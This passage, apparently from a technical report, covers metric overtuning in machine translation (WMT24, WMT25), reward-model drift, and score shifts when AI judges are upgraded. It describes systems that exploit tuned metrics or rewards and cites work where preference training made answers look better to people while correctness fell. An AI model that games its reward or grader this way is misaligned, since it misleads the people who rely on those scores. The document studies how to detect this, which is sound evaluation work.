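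When MBR decoding used COMET to choose translations, COMET scores rose by almost 2 points on average even among translations whose chrF score had not changed. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though by less. So COMET can be misleading even for a system that never used it.

### When a falling score is harmless

Overlap metrics such as chrF and BLEU also penalise good paraphrases, so the drop in both scores doesn't prove that the translations got worse. If COMET overrates free paraphrases and BLEU underrates them, the covariance in the formula above can be negative, and BLEU can fall while quality rises. With the same variances as before and a covariance of −1.2, a 3-point gain in the tuned score comes with a 1.5-point rise in quality but a 0.3-point fall in the checking score.

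The experiments by Fernandes and colleagues include examples of both harm and improvement. They compared four ways of choosing among candidate translations:

- Fixed reranking kept the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score.
- Tuned reranking used a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation system's own probability, with the weights set to maximise COMET on separate data.
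- MBR decoding used COMET.
- A combined method shortlisted candidates by tuned reranking and then applied MBR.

The table gives their results for English-to-Russian translation. People rated the translations from 1 to 5. In a separate evaluation, annotators marked each error as minor, major or critical, and more serious errors lower the error-based score more.

| Method | BLEU | COMET | Human rating | Error-based score |
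| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 23.86 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.78 |
| Fixed reranking | 20.32 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 22.42 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 85.97 |
| MBR | 23.67 | 0.624 | 3.66 | 83.65 |
| Combined | 23.21 | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.78 |

All four methods raised COMET and lowered BLEU. A developer with only those two scores would have had to trust COMET and accept all four methods, or trust BLEU and reject them all. Human raters found that fixed reranking made the translations worse, with critical errors rising from 49 to 80, while the other three methods maintained or improved quality. Fixed reranking and MBR had almost the same COMET score, but their human ratings differed by 0.41.

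The results on the other datasets were less dramatic. On one English-to-German set, fixed reranking lowered the human rating by only 0.01. On the other, none of the methods improved significantly on the baseline. With a smaller translation model trained on much less data, tuned reranking, MBR and the combined method were all rated significantly higher than the baseline in both languages tested. Using metrics to choose translations can therefore help, and a developer who rejected every system whose BLEU score fell would have missed some real improvements.

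BLEU was still informative. Fixed reranking had the lowest BLEU score and the lowest human rating in all four settings, so a large fall in overlap is a good reason to ask people to read the text. But the size of the fall doesn't replace their judgement. On English-to-German news, MBR cut BLEU from 36.01 to 33.04 but hardly changed the human rating, from 4.28 to 4.27.

Pombal and colleagues had no human ratings for their own MBR experiment, so it is unclear whether the drop in chrF from 43.23 to 39.75 made the translations worse for readers. They instead used English-to-Chinese translations that people had scored for the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT24). They measured how far Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR led four other systems on COMET and on human scores, and did the same for GPT-4, which had not used COMET. Tower's leads on COMET were too large relative to its leads on human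 scores. This supports the claim that COMET overstated the improvement, but not that MBR made the translations worse.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Human ratings are expensive, so Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the contaminated score with other automatic scores. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET would have given a translation if nobody had tuned on COMET. It works as follows:

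1. Collect translations from at least one system that was not tuned on COMET.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with several other metrics. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the translations from every system in the comparison with the other metrics, and feed those scores to the model.
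5. Use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones, and average them for each system.

Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of the four other scores have an average COMET score of 86. If an MBR translation has the same four scores but a COMET score of 89, MintAdjust gives it 86, removing the 3 points that the other scores don't predict. The method needs no human ratings, but the developer has to know which metric was used for tuning.

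WMT24 was a suitable test because Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR had come first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not on human scores. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how closely metrics agreed with people when comparing Tower-v2 with the other systems. For each pair of systems, this measure takes the statistical confidence that one is better, first from human scores and then from the metric's scores, and subtracts the difference from 1. A perfect metric would average 1. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with three strong systems, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

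| Metric | All systems | Strong systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

COMET did better than every other single metric here, even though the Tower system had used it to choose its translations. Evaluating with a different metric, as is usually advised, would have made the ranking slightly less accurate, or much less accurate if that metric were chrF.

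MintAdjust's advantage across all systems is 0.0001, which is negligible. Among strong systems it is 0.007, and more than half of that comes from one language pair, Japanese to Chinese. Across all systems, the method raised accuracy for English to Japanese from 0.55 to 0.60 but lowered it for English to Ukrainian from 0.81 to 0.72.

Pombal and colleagues also tried other sets of metrics and training systems. The best version, which was trained on all the untuned systems and used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, reached 0.8656 over all systems. This gain is more useful, but it comes from the best of 18 versions measured on the same data, so the winner's curse applies.

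The method also has a weakness that better training can't remove. If CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX share COMET's error, they overrate the same translation, which raises the prediction too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that using varied metrics will reduce the effect. But when they used only overlap metrics, which are least likely to share the error, accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65.

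### The 2025 translation competition

The conference's 2025 competition, WMT25, was a larger test of whether several metrics together can withstand tuning. It compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and the rest collected by the organisers. Before the human results were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics.

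The ranking, AutoRank, was meant to limit that bias. For most languages it averaged five scores, three from the metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi and two from the AI judges GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations with a prompt called GEMBA. The organisers noted that the learned metrics correlate with each other and that some teams had used GEMBA as a reward.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it did considerably worse with human annotators. They give each system a range of ranks because some differences are too small to be reliable. Shy-hunyuan-MT's range included first place only for English to Italian and English to Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top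 group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

Other systems moved too, in both directions. In this table the human rank counts a professional translation as one of the competitors.

| English into | System | Automatic place | Human rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 9–16 |
| Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 2–5 |
| Russian | CommandA-WMT | 2 | 6–9 |
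| Russian | Claude-4 | 12 | 3–5 |
| Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 5 |

The organisers suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT fell because its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on xCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank used related but not identical metrics, with a smaller xCOMET and different judges. The organisers add that some other systems that fell had also used metrics in training or reranking.

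Among the separate scores behind AutoRank, MetricX and xCOMET both put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini for English into Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian. The organisers do not name MetricX among the rewards, so it may have overrated the same features as xCOMET. The GPT-4.1 judge put Gemini ahead in all nine languages, and human annotators did the same in every language except Korean. AutoRank hid this disagreement by averaging the judge's score with four others. But without the human results, it would be hard to tell that the judge's ranking was mostly right, and the same judge gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's Egyptian Arabic translations 75 out of 100, whereas people gave them 3.2.

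That collapse in Arabic probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task was to write Egyptian Arabic, and the organisers think that metrics which ignore the target language would miss this. Several other systems with good AutoRank scores also received single-digit human scores on this task.

Some results favoured the tuned system. Shy-hunyuan-MT came second in the human rankings for Russian and Czech. In 10 language pairs, it was the best system in the category for models with publicly released weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on metrics may well have improved it, but we can't tell by how much because the competition didn't include the same model without that training.

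The automatic ranking still mattered after the human evaluation because people couldn't assess every entry. The organisers used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human scoring, giving priority to the best eight in the size-limited category. A system that ranked higher because of overtuning could therefore take the place of one that readers would have preferred. For English to Japanese, the 25 systems that weren't chosen had AutoRank as their official result. The organisers planned no human evaluation for another 15 language pairs.

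## How a fixed metric loses agreement with people over time

The organisers of the 2025 translation competition also ran a contest for metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics with human ratings of the competition's translations. One was COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET trained partly on ratings of translations from 2017 to 2019. COMET-22 had not changed since its release, but large language models had written many of the 2025 translations, and some developers had tuned their systems on metrics. BLEU, a metric from 2002, matched human judgements of which systems were better more closely than COMET-22 did.

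### Labels from an earlier model

Developers validate a metric by measuring how well its scores correlate with human ratings of particular texts. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this correlation "criterion validity". It depends on the texts as well as the metric, so it can fall when the texts change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on text like its training data and how well it does so on the tuned model's text.

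A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences on every possible text, so training finds the one that best fits the texts people compared. When a developer tunes a summariser against it, each update makes the summaries less like those texts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, express the problem as an inequality:

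loss on new text, reward model fitted to old text ≥ loss on new text, reward model fitted to new text,

where the loss measures how badly a reward model predicts people's choices. The two sides are equal before tuning starts, but usually not afterwards. The inequality holds even with unlimited comparisons of old text, so collecting more of them can't close the gap.

Ackermann and colleagues showed the effect in a toy problem where each output was a point on a plane and its true quality was the height of a bumpy surface above that point. The reward model was accurate near the starting point but quickly became less accurate as tuning moved away from it, and true quality rose and then fell.

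One remedy is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, without new labels, giving more weight to pairs that the tuned model is more likely to write than the original model was. If the tuned model is three times as likely to write one summary and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. On summaries of Reddit posts, this method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a stronger reward model as the judge.

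Those results are only weak evidence for the explanation, because most of the gain may have come from another change. In a single-run comparison, Ackermann and colleagues kept the old reward model and changed only the KL penalty, so that it measured distance from a more recent version of the tuned model. This raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which shrinks a millionfold difference between two weights to about 1.4%.

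A metric can lose agreement with people even when no model is tuned on it, as ROUGE did when Stiennon and colleagues tuned a summariser on a reward model instead.

### A record of four releases

A developer who records the metric's score and a human rating for every release can see the two diverge. In this invented example, both scales run from 0 to 100, and people rate a new sample of text from each release.

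| Release | Metric | Human rating | Gap | Change in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 62 | 8 | |
| 2 | 74 | 65 | 9 | +1 |
| 3 | 78 | 65 | 13 | +4 |
| 4 | 81 | 63 | 18 | +5 |

The initial gap of 8 means little, because a metric and a group of raters can use the same scale differently. Release 2 is not a concern, since people also rated it higher. The developer should have checked the metric at release 3, when it rose by another 4 points while the human rating stayed the same. A developer who waited for the human rating to fall would have tuned one more release against a metric that had stopped tracking quality.

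Whether a 4-point widening is more than noise depends mainly on the number of human ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and each average covers 400 texts, the difference between two releases has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the widening at release 3 is nearly three standard errors. With 100 texts per release, it would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the developer would need more ratings to be confident.

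Correlation would have given a later warning. Over the first three releases, the metric and the human rating have a correlation of 0.87, so the metric would still seem reliable when a check is due. Adding the fourth release lowers the correlation to 0.31.

### When systems become similar

A falling correlation doesn't prove that anyone has exploited the metric. The systems may simply have become closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. If a metric's score is true quality plus an independent error, then

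correlation = SD(quality) / √(SD(quality)² + SD(error)²),

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose the error has an SD of 5. If the systems' true quality has an SD of 10, the correlation is 0.89. If the weaker systems improve until the SD of quality is 3, the correlation falls to 0.51, although the metric's errors are no larger than before.

Statisticians call this range restriction. There is no artifact to remove, but the metric becomes less useful for choosing between systems, because a system that scores 10 points above the mean is now only 2.6 points better on average, instead of 8.

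Correlation can also stay high while the metric overrates tuned text, as in Wahi's example of a metric that adds a constant to true quality. These are the correlations in four invented cases, each with an error standard deviation of 5 before any overrating.

| Systems | Correlation | Average metric score minus human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied quality, none overrated | 0.89 | 0 |
| Similar quality, none overrated | 0.51 | 0 |
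| Varied quality, all overrated by 10 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Similar quality, half overrated by 10 | 0.39 | 0 for one half, 10 for the other |

The last column is the signed gap. Exploitation raises it, but range restriction does not change it. If the metric and the raters use different scales, the developer can fit a line that converts metric scores into human ratings using the untuned systems, then apply it to the tuned systems.

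Comparing tuned and untuned systems on the same test helps rule out other explanations for a metric's disagreement with people. A harder test might inflate every system's scores relative to human ratings, but exploitation of the metric should inflate the tuned systems' scores more. The comparison needs fresh human labels for current outputs. Hiding some old outputs among the new ones can show whether the raters have become stricter.

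In *CogEvol* (2026), the reward gave 128 generated teaching pages an average score of 0.54, while human raters gave them an average of 0.25 after conversion to the same scale. A single measurement can't show whether tuning caused this large gap, and some of the pages came from a small model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Fresh labels don't help if the raters share the metric's errors. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human preferences made a model's answers look better to people while the answers' correctness stagnated or fell. The signed gap could look normal in such a case, so someone would have to check whether the answers are correct.

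### Agreement during training

One of the steepest measured declines comes from image generation. Across several runs in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), the median rank correlation between a frozen verifier and an external panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over five checkpoints, and agreement fell in every run. Range restriction could account for part of the decline if the images became more alike in quality.

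Updating the verifier on images it had labelled itself improved agreement only briefly. Agreement peaked at 0.50 after the first update and at 0.19 after the fourth. These labels add no outside information about quality, so they can't correct the verifier's mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy on existing stories predicts how well it trains a story-writing model. They trained AI judges to choose between pairs of human-written Reddit stories, with a larger model's choices as the gold labels, and then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the Reddit stories at every size. But the models trained by judges that gave only a verdict usually wrote better stories, reaching a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons.

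Training one of the reasoning judges, which has 4 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on the Reddit stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with this improved judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, based on head-to-head comparisons between stories, which was higher than the peak with the original judge. By step 460, its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the writer trained with the original judge.

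The gold model in that experiment was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories. Like the training stories, these were written by people, so the gold model's own agreement with readers may have fallen as the writers changed. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

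A fixed metric can also remain reliable throughout a run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They had calibrated these estimates on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The gap between the reward and correctness stayed stable over 100 steps and 25,600 answers. The trained model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with a reward based on the answer key.

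The reward was less reliable on problems that the model usually failed, where it averaged 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct. A developer should check the signed gap for each kind of input, since an overall average can hide a large gap on one of them. The result is encouraging, but the run was short, and the researchers' own company built the reward model. Mathematical correctness is also easier to define than the quality of a story.

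### Outliers and the original validation

A metric can also appear to lose agreement with people because its original correlation was misleadingly high. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed how much one or two very bad translation systems could inflate a metric's correlation with human judgements.

Across the 22 English-to-German systems in the 2019 competition, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human scores. Removing two outliers lowered it to 0.81. For YiSi-2, which compares the meaning of a translation with its source, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the remaining 20 were almost unrelated to human scores.

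Mathur and colleagues identified outliers using only the human scores, by how far each system's score was from the median, so they didn't discard a system just because a metric had misjudged it. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati to English, removing one outlier raised BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.83 to 0.97.

The competition's organisers had also found that in seven of 18 language pairs, correlations shrank as they restricted the comparison to the best systems, and some became negative for the best four. This suggested that metrics fail on strong systems, but Mathur and colleagues found that samples of four were too unstable to show that. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. They suggested that the systems in such small groups may have been too close in quality, which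 is the same range-restriction problem.

### How metrics handled the 2025 systems

Lavie and colleagues came closer to separating exploitation from range restriction. They measured each metric's soft pairwise accuracy on all the translation systems, then again without the systems that developers might have tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

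| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Removing the tuned systems improved the learned metrics' agreement with people but made little difference for BLEU, chrF or GPT-4.1. A change in the range of quality would probably have affected all the metrics, so exploitation explains this pattern better.

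Sentinel-cand, a deliberately limited metric that scores a translation without the source or a reference, improved more than any other metric in the comparison. This suggests that tuned systems write in a style that learned metrics score highly regardless of the source, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

Exploitation explains only part of COMET-22's poor result, because even without the tuned systems it did no better than BLEU. Lavie and colleagues point out that the 2025 texts were longer and harder and that the competition covered a wider variety of languages, but they do not settle what caused the result.

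Overlap metrics can penalise strong systems for producing translations that are better than the human reference. In 2025, human raters ranked the English to Chinese reference between 11th and 13th out of 19. The references for two other language pairs also ranked below many of the systems.

BLEU's average agreement with people was 0.15 lower in the three language pairs where the reference translation did not come first than in five pairs where it did, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. The language pairs differ in other ways too, but a fixed metric could plausibly become less useful in this way as translation improves, even if nobody tunes on it.

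### From BLEU to AI judges

BLEU has remained mostly unchanged since 2002, but its agreement with people has varied. Mathur and colleagues cite a review by Reiter (2018) in which BLEU's correlation with human judgements of translation between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most years up to 2012, possibly because the competition included good rule-based systems that tended to receive low BLEU scores. It was high for the neural systems that later became dominant. A fixed metric can therefore gain or lose agreement with people when the text it scores changes.

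Researchers argued for replacing BLEU largely because it made mistakes when comparing systems. Mathur and colleagues found that a lead of 1 to 2 BLEU points, typical of published papers, reflected a real improvement, as judged by people, only about half the time. They recommended using chrF, or metrics that use language models to compare meaning, such as YiSi-1 and ESIM. Learned metrics such as COMET also agreed with people better than BLEU did at the time.

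Developers then began tuning systems on learned metrics, which weakened the case for using those metrics to evaluate systems. In 2025, the metrics that best matched people's ranking of systems were GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. But AI judges may lose this advantage if developers tune on them too.

Older metrics are still useful for comparing different translations of the same text. Lavie and colleagues found that YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore agreed best with people on this task, and GPT-4.1 did much worse. A developer might therefore use an AI judge to compare two systems, but an overlap metric to compare two translations of a text if a good reference is available.

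Each new metric made earlier results harder to compare. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly in the same direction. Their estimates were 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. These figures help readers interpret a lead on one metric, but readers can't use them to convert an old BLEU score into a COMET score.

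Even a new version of the same metric can give scores that aren't comparable with the old ones. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Google's MetricX on a different language model and removed its upper limit of 25 points. The limit suited single sentences, but a long document with eight major errors, at 5 penalty points each, should score 40. Switching to the new version could therefore worsen the average score on the same documents.

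The human ratings changed too. Until 2023, raters, most of them non-experts, scored translations from 0 to 100. From 2020, professional translators also marked individual errors for some language pairs. In 2024, the competition introduced a method that combines marked errors with an overall score.

The organisers also changed how they measured agreement between metrics and people. They replaced Spearman's rank correlation with Pearson's correlation in 2014, used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, and then adopted soft pairwise accuracy. The difference between BLEU's scores of 0.97 in 2019 and 0.770 in 2025 therefore doesn't measure how much agreement it lost. The latest change made little difference to BLEU's score, which would have been 0.767 in 2025 under ordinary pairwise accuracy.

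A developer who changes metrics can still compare old and new results by keeping the old translations and scoring them again with the new metric. This works as long as the new metric stays available for later comparisons, which is more certain for COMET-22, since anyone can store a copy, than for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI can withdraw or replace.

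## What changes when an AI judge is replaced

A provider can change an AI judge while the text being judged stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark the same 977 student essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000, although the previous upgrade, from Sonnet 4 to 4.5, had raised it by 45. All five version changes in the study shifted the marks, two up and three down. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study because its provider had classed it as a legacy model, so a developer may have to change judges without wanting to.

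### Three kinds of change

Suppose a judge scores five texts 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and its replacement scores the same texts in one of three ways. The pass mark is 5.

| Text | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 7 |
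| Passes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Recalibration means converting the new judge's scores to the old scale with one rule for all texts. For the shifted scale, subtracting 1 from each new score gives the old score exactly. Without that correction, an extra text passes, even though the ranking is the same.

When the order changes, the average and the number of passes can both stay the same, so a developer who checked only those figures would miss the change. No rule that keeps higher scores higher can restore the old ranking. A lookup table that swapped 2 with 4 and 7 with 9 would restore it for these five texts, but the developer could build that table only because they already have the old scores. The table would fail if the new judge gave the same score to two texts that the old judge had rated differently. Lost resolution is an extreme case of this, because any rule turns five 7s into five identical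 scores.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe all three changes with one formula:

score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a text on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the total into a score. Changing b shifts the scale, while changing w can reverse the order of two texts. Suppose one proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 5 and 8. The first wins by 6.8 to 5.9 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but loses by 5.6 to 6.8 with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If g becomes almost flat, the judge may still assess the texts differently but give them all the same score.

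### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They used three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, so they knew that no version had changed during the study. The judges scored research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of these submissions and identified their flaws.

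Of the 348 proposals, Zhang and Yang set aside 48 as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary submissions). They used another 220 to check whether results on the anchors held more widely, and the remaining 80 mainly to test the effect of giving the judges extra information. They registered their methods and planned analyses before each of the six stages, and logged 17 later amendments, each made before they saw the results it affected.

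The table gives shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation (SD). The last column is the share of the old judge's top 30% that the new judge did not select.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Gap between clean and flawed anchors | Top 30% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
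| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's change was mostly a shift in scale, large enough to refute the idea that newer judges are always harsher. Gemma's average shift was only suggestive, because the confidence interval on the wider pool included zero and the result on the anchors was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

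Although Gemma's scores changed little on average, the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. Spreading scores more widely could produce that pattern without changing the order of the proposals. Rank agreement is stronger evidence that the order changed. It was 0.51 between the two versions, but 0.70 or more when either version scored the same proposals twice. The new order may well have been better, since the new version's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

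New Mistral distinguished less finely between proposals than the old version, giving 93% of them the same score. The average shift is therefore not very informative. The 59% figure also needs careful interpretation, because at most 7% of proposals could score above the common value, so a tie-breaking rule had to fill at least 23 of every 30 places in the top 30%. The old version was also unreliable, since 38% of its own top 30% changed when it scored the proposals again.

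Zhang and Yang later estimated how much more the selection changed between versions than it did, on average, when the same version scored the proposals twice. The difference was about 14 percentage points for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. By this measure, Gemma's upgrade, which looked best by the reviewers' ratings, changed the selection most.

New Mistral still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Unlike the old version, it also listed more defects in flawed anchors than in clean ones, so the problem was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of anchors that received the most common score from 90% to 65%. When the same model reviewed 48 pieces of code, its scores did not collapse. A developer might therefore be able to keep such a judge by changing the prompt, but would have to test it on the kind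 of text it will score.

### Giving both versions the same facts

A new judge might score a proposal differently because its training gave it more knowledge of the subject or included the paper itself. New Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals from memory, compared with 12% for old Qwen. If a difference in knowledge explains why the two versions score differently, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

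Zhang and Yang had a third model extract about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as the planned datasets. They gave the same list to both versions of Qwen and Gemma. As a placebo, they tried general statements about the research area that contained no information about the proposal.

| Information supplied | Qwen: new version more lenient by | Gemma: new version stricter by |
| --- | --- | --- |
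| Scoring rubric only | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Rubric and facts about the proposal | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Rubric and general statements | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

Across both models, the real facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 SD (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The irrelevant statements narrowed it at least as much. Zhang and Yang conclude that the small effect came from the prompt's format, not from the information.

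This is good evidence that neutral background facts don't narrow the gap between the versions. Some difference in knowledge could still contribute to it, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Short lists of defects based on the reviewers' comments covered 29% and appeared to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a registered repeat with Mistral found no effect. Nobody has yet tried evidence written by experts.

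### Whether to calibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a set of anchors that includes texts known to be good and texts known to be flawed, and the developer then checks three things in order:

1. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or if it separates clean from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 SD, the developer withholds it.
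2. If the two versions agree on the ranking less than either version does with its own second scoring, the developer rescores the old texts with the new judge or keeps the old judge.
3. If the versions give different pass-or-fail decisions on more than 10% of the anchors, the developer calibrates the scores.

The order matters because calibration can make the average look right while individual scores are still wrong. Zhang and Yang registered a requirement that a straight-line formula fitted to 24 anchors explain at least two thirds of the average shift on other proposals. The formula missed this target for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fit a reliable slope.

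Fitting the formula to 80 proposals from the wider pool typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the differences between individual scores by less than 8% for either model. Sunkavalli found a similar limit with student essays. Calibrating each version on 100 essays that people had marked removed almost all of the false 133-point decline. But across the panel of judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160.

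Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash. In both cases they concluded that the developer should calibrate.

The two GPT versions also scored the 220 proposals in the wider pool. They made different pass-or-fail decisions on 33% of the proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

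These tests used the thresholds for the first and third checks only. The second check would have changed the decision for the GPT pair. On the anchors, rank agreement between the versions was 0.85, below each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92), so the published rule requires rescoring. With 48 anchors, a difference that small could be noise, but the gap was larger on the wider pool, where agreement was 0.66 between versions and 0.82 for GPT-5.5 with itself. A developer should check the ranking on a larger sample before relying on calibration.

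### Which upgrades made judges more accurate

A replacement judge can give different scores without being better at judging. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges' judgments with reference labels on four datasets, three of which asked the judge to pick the better of two answers. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2, from M2 to M2.7.

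The move from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 was the only step that produced a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges, and gave a smaller gain on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Larger steps up in size did not help consistently. On a third dataset, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% and the smallest model 77.9%. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

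Two judges with equal accuracy can make very different decisions. If each chooses the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, they could disagree on as many as 60, because each judge's 30 mistakes could be on pairs the other got right. Replacing a judge with an equally accurate one can therefore change which system wins a close contest.

Yang and colleagues also tested for biases that a tuned model could exploit. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdict 32% of the time and the MiniMax judges' verdicts 12% to 15% of the time. On a measure of how much judges favoured answers with irrelevant padding, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 0.547 and the MiniMax judges scored about 0.13. Stronger judges were less biased, but a developer still needs to randomise the order of the answers and watch for padding.

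Majority voting over repeated judgements barely improved accuracy, because the same judge tended to repeat its mistakes. For the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Repeated scoring is more useful for measuring how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance, which a developer has to know before attributing a difference in verdicts to a new version of the judge.

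### Did the system change, or the judge?

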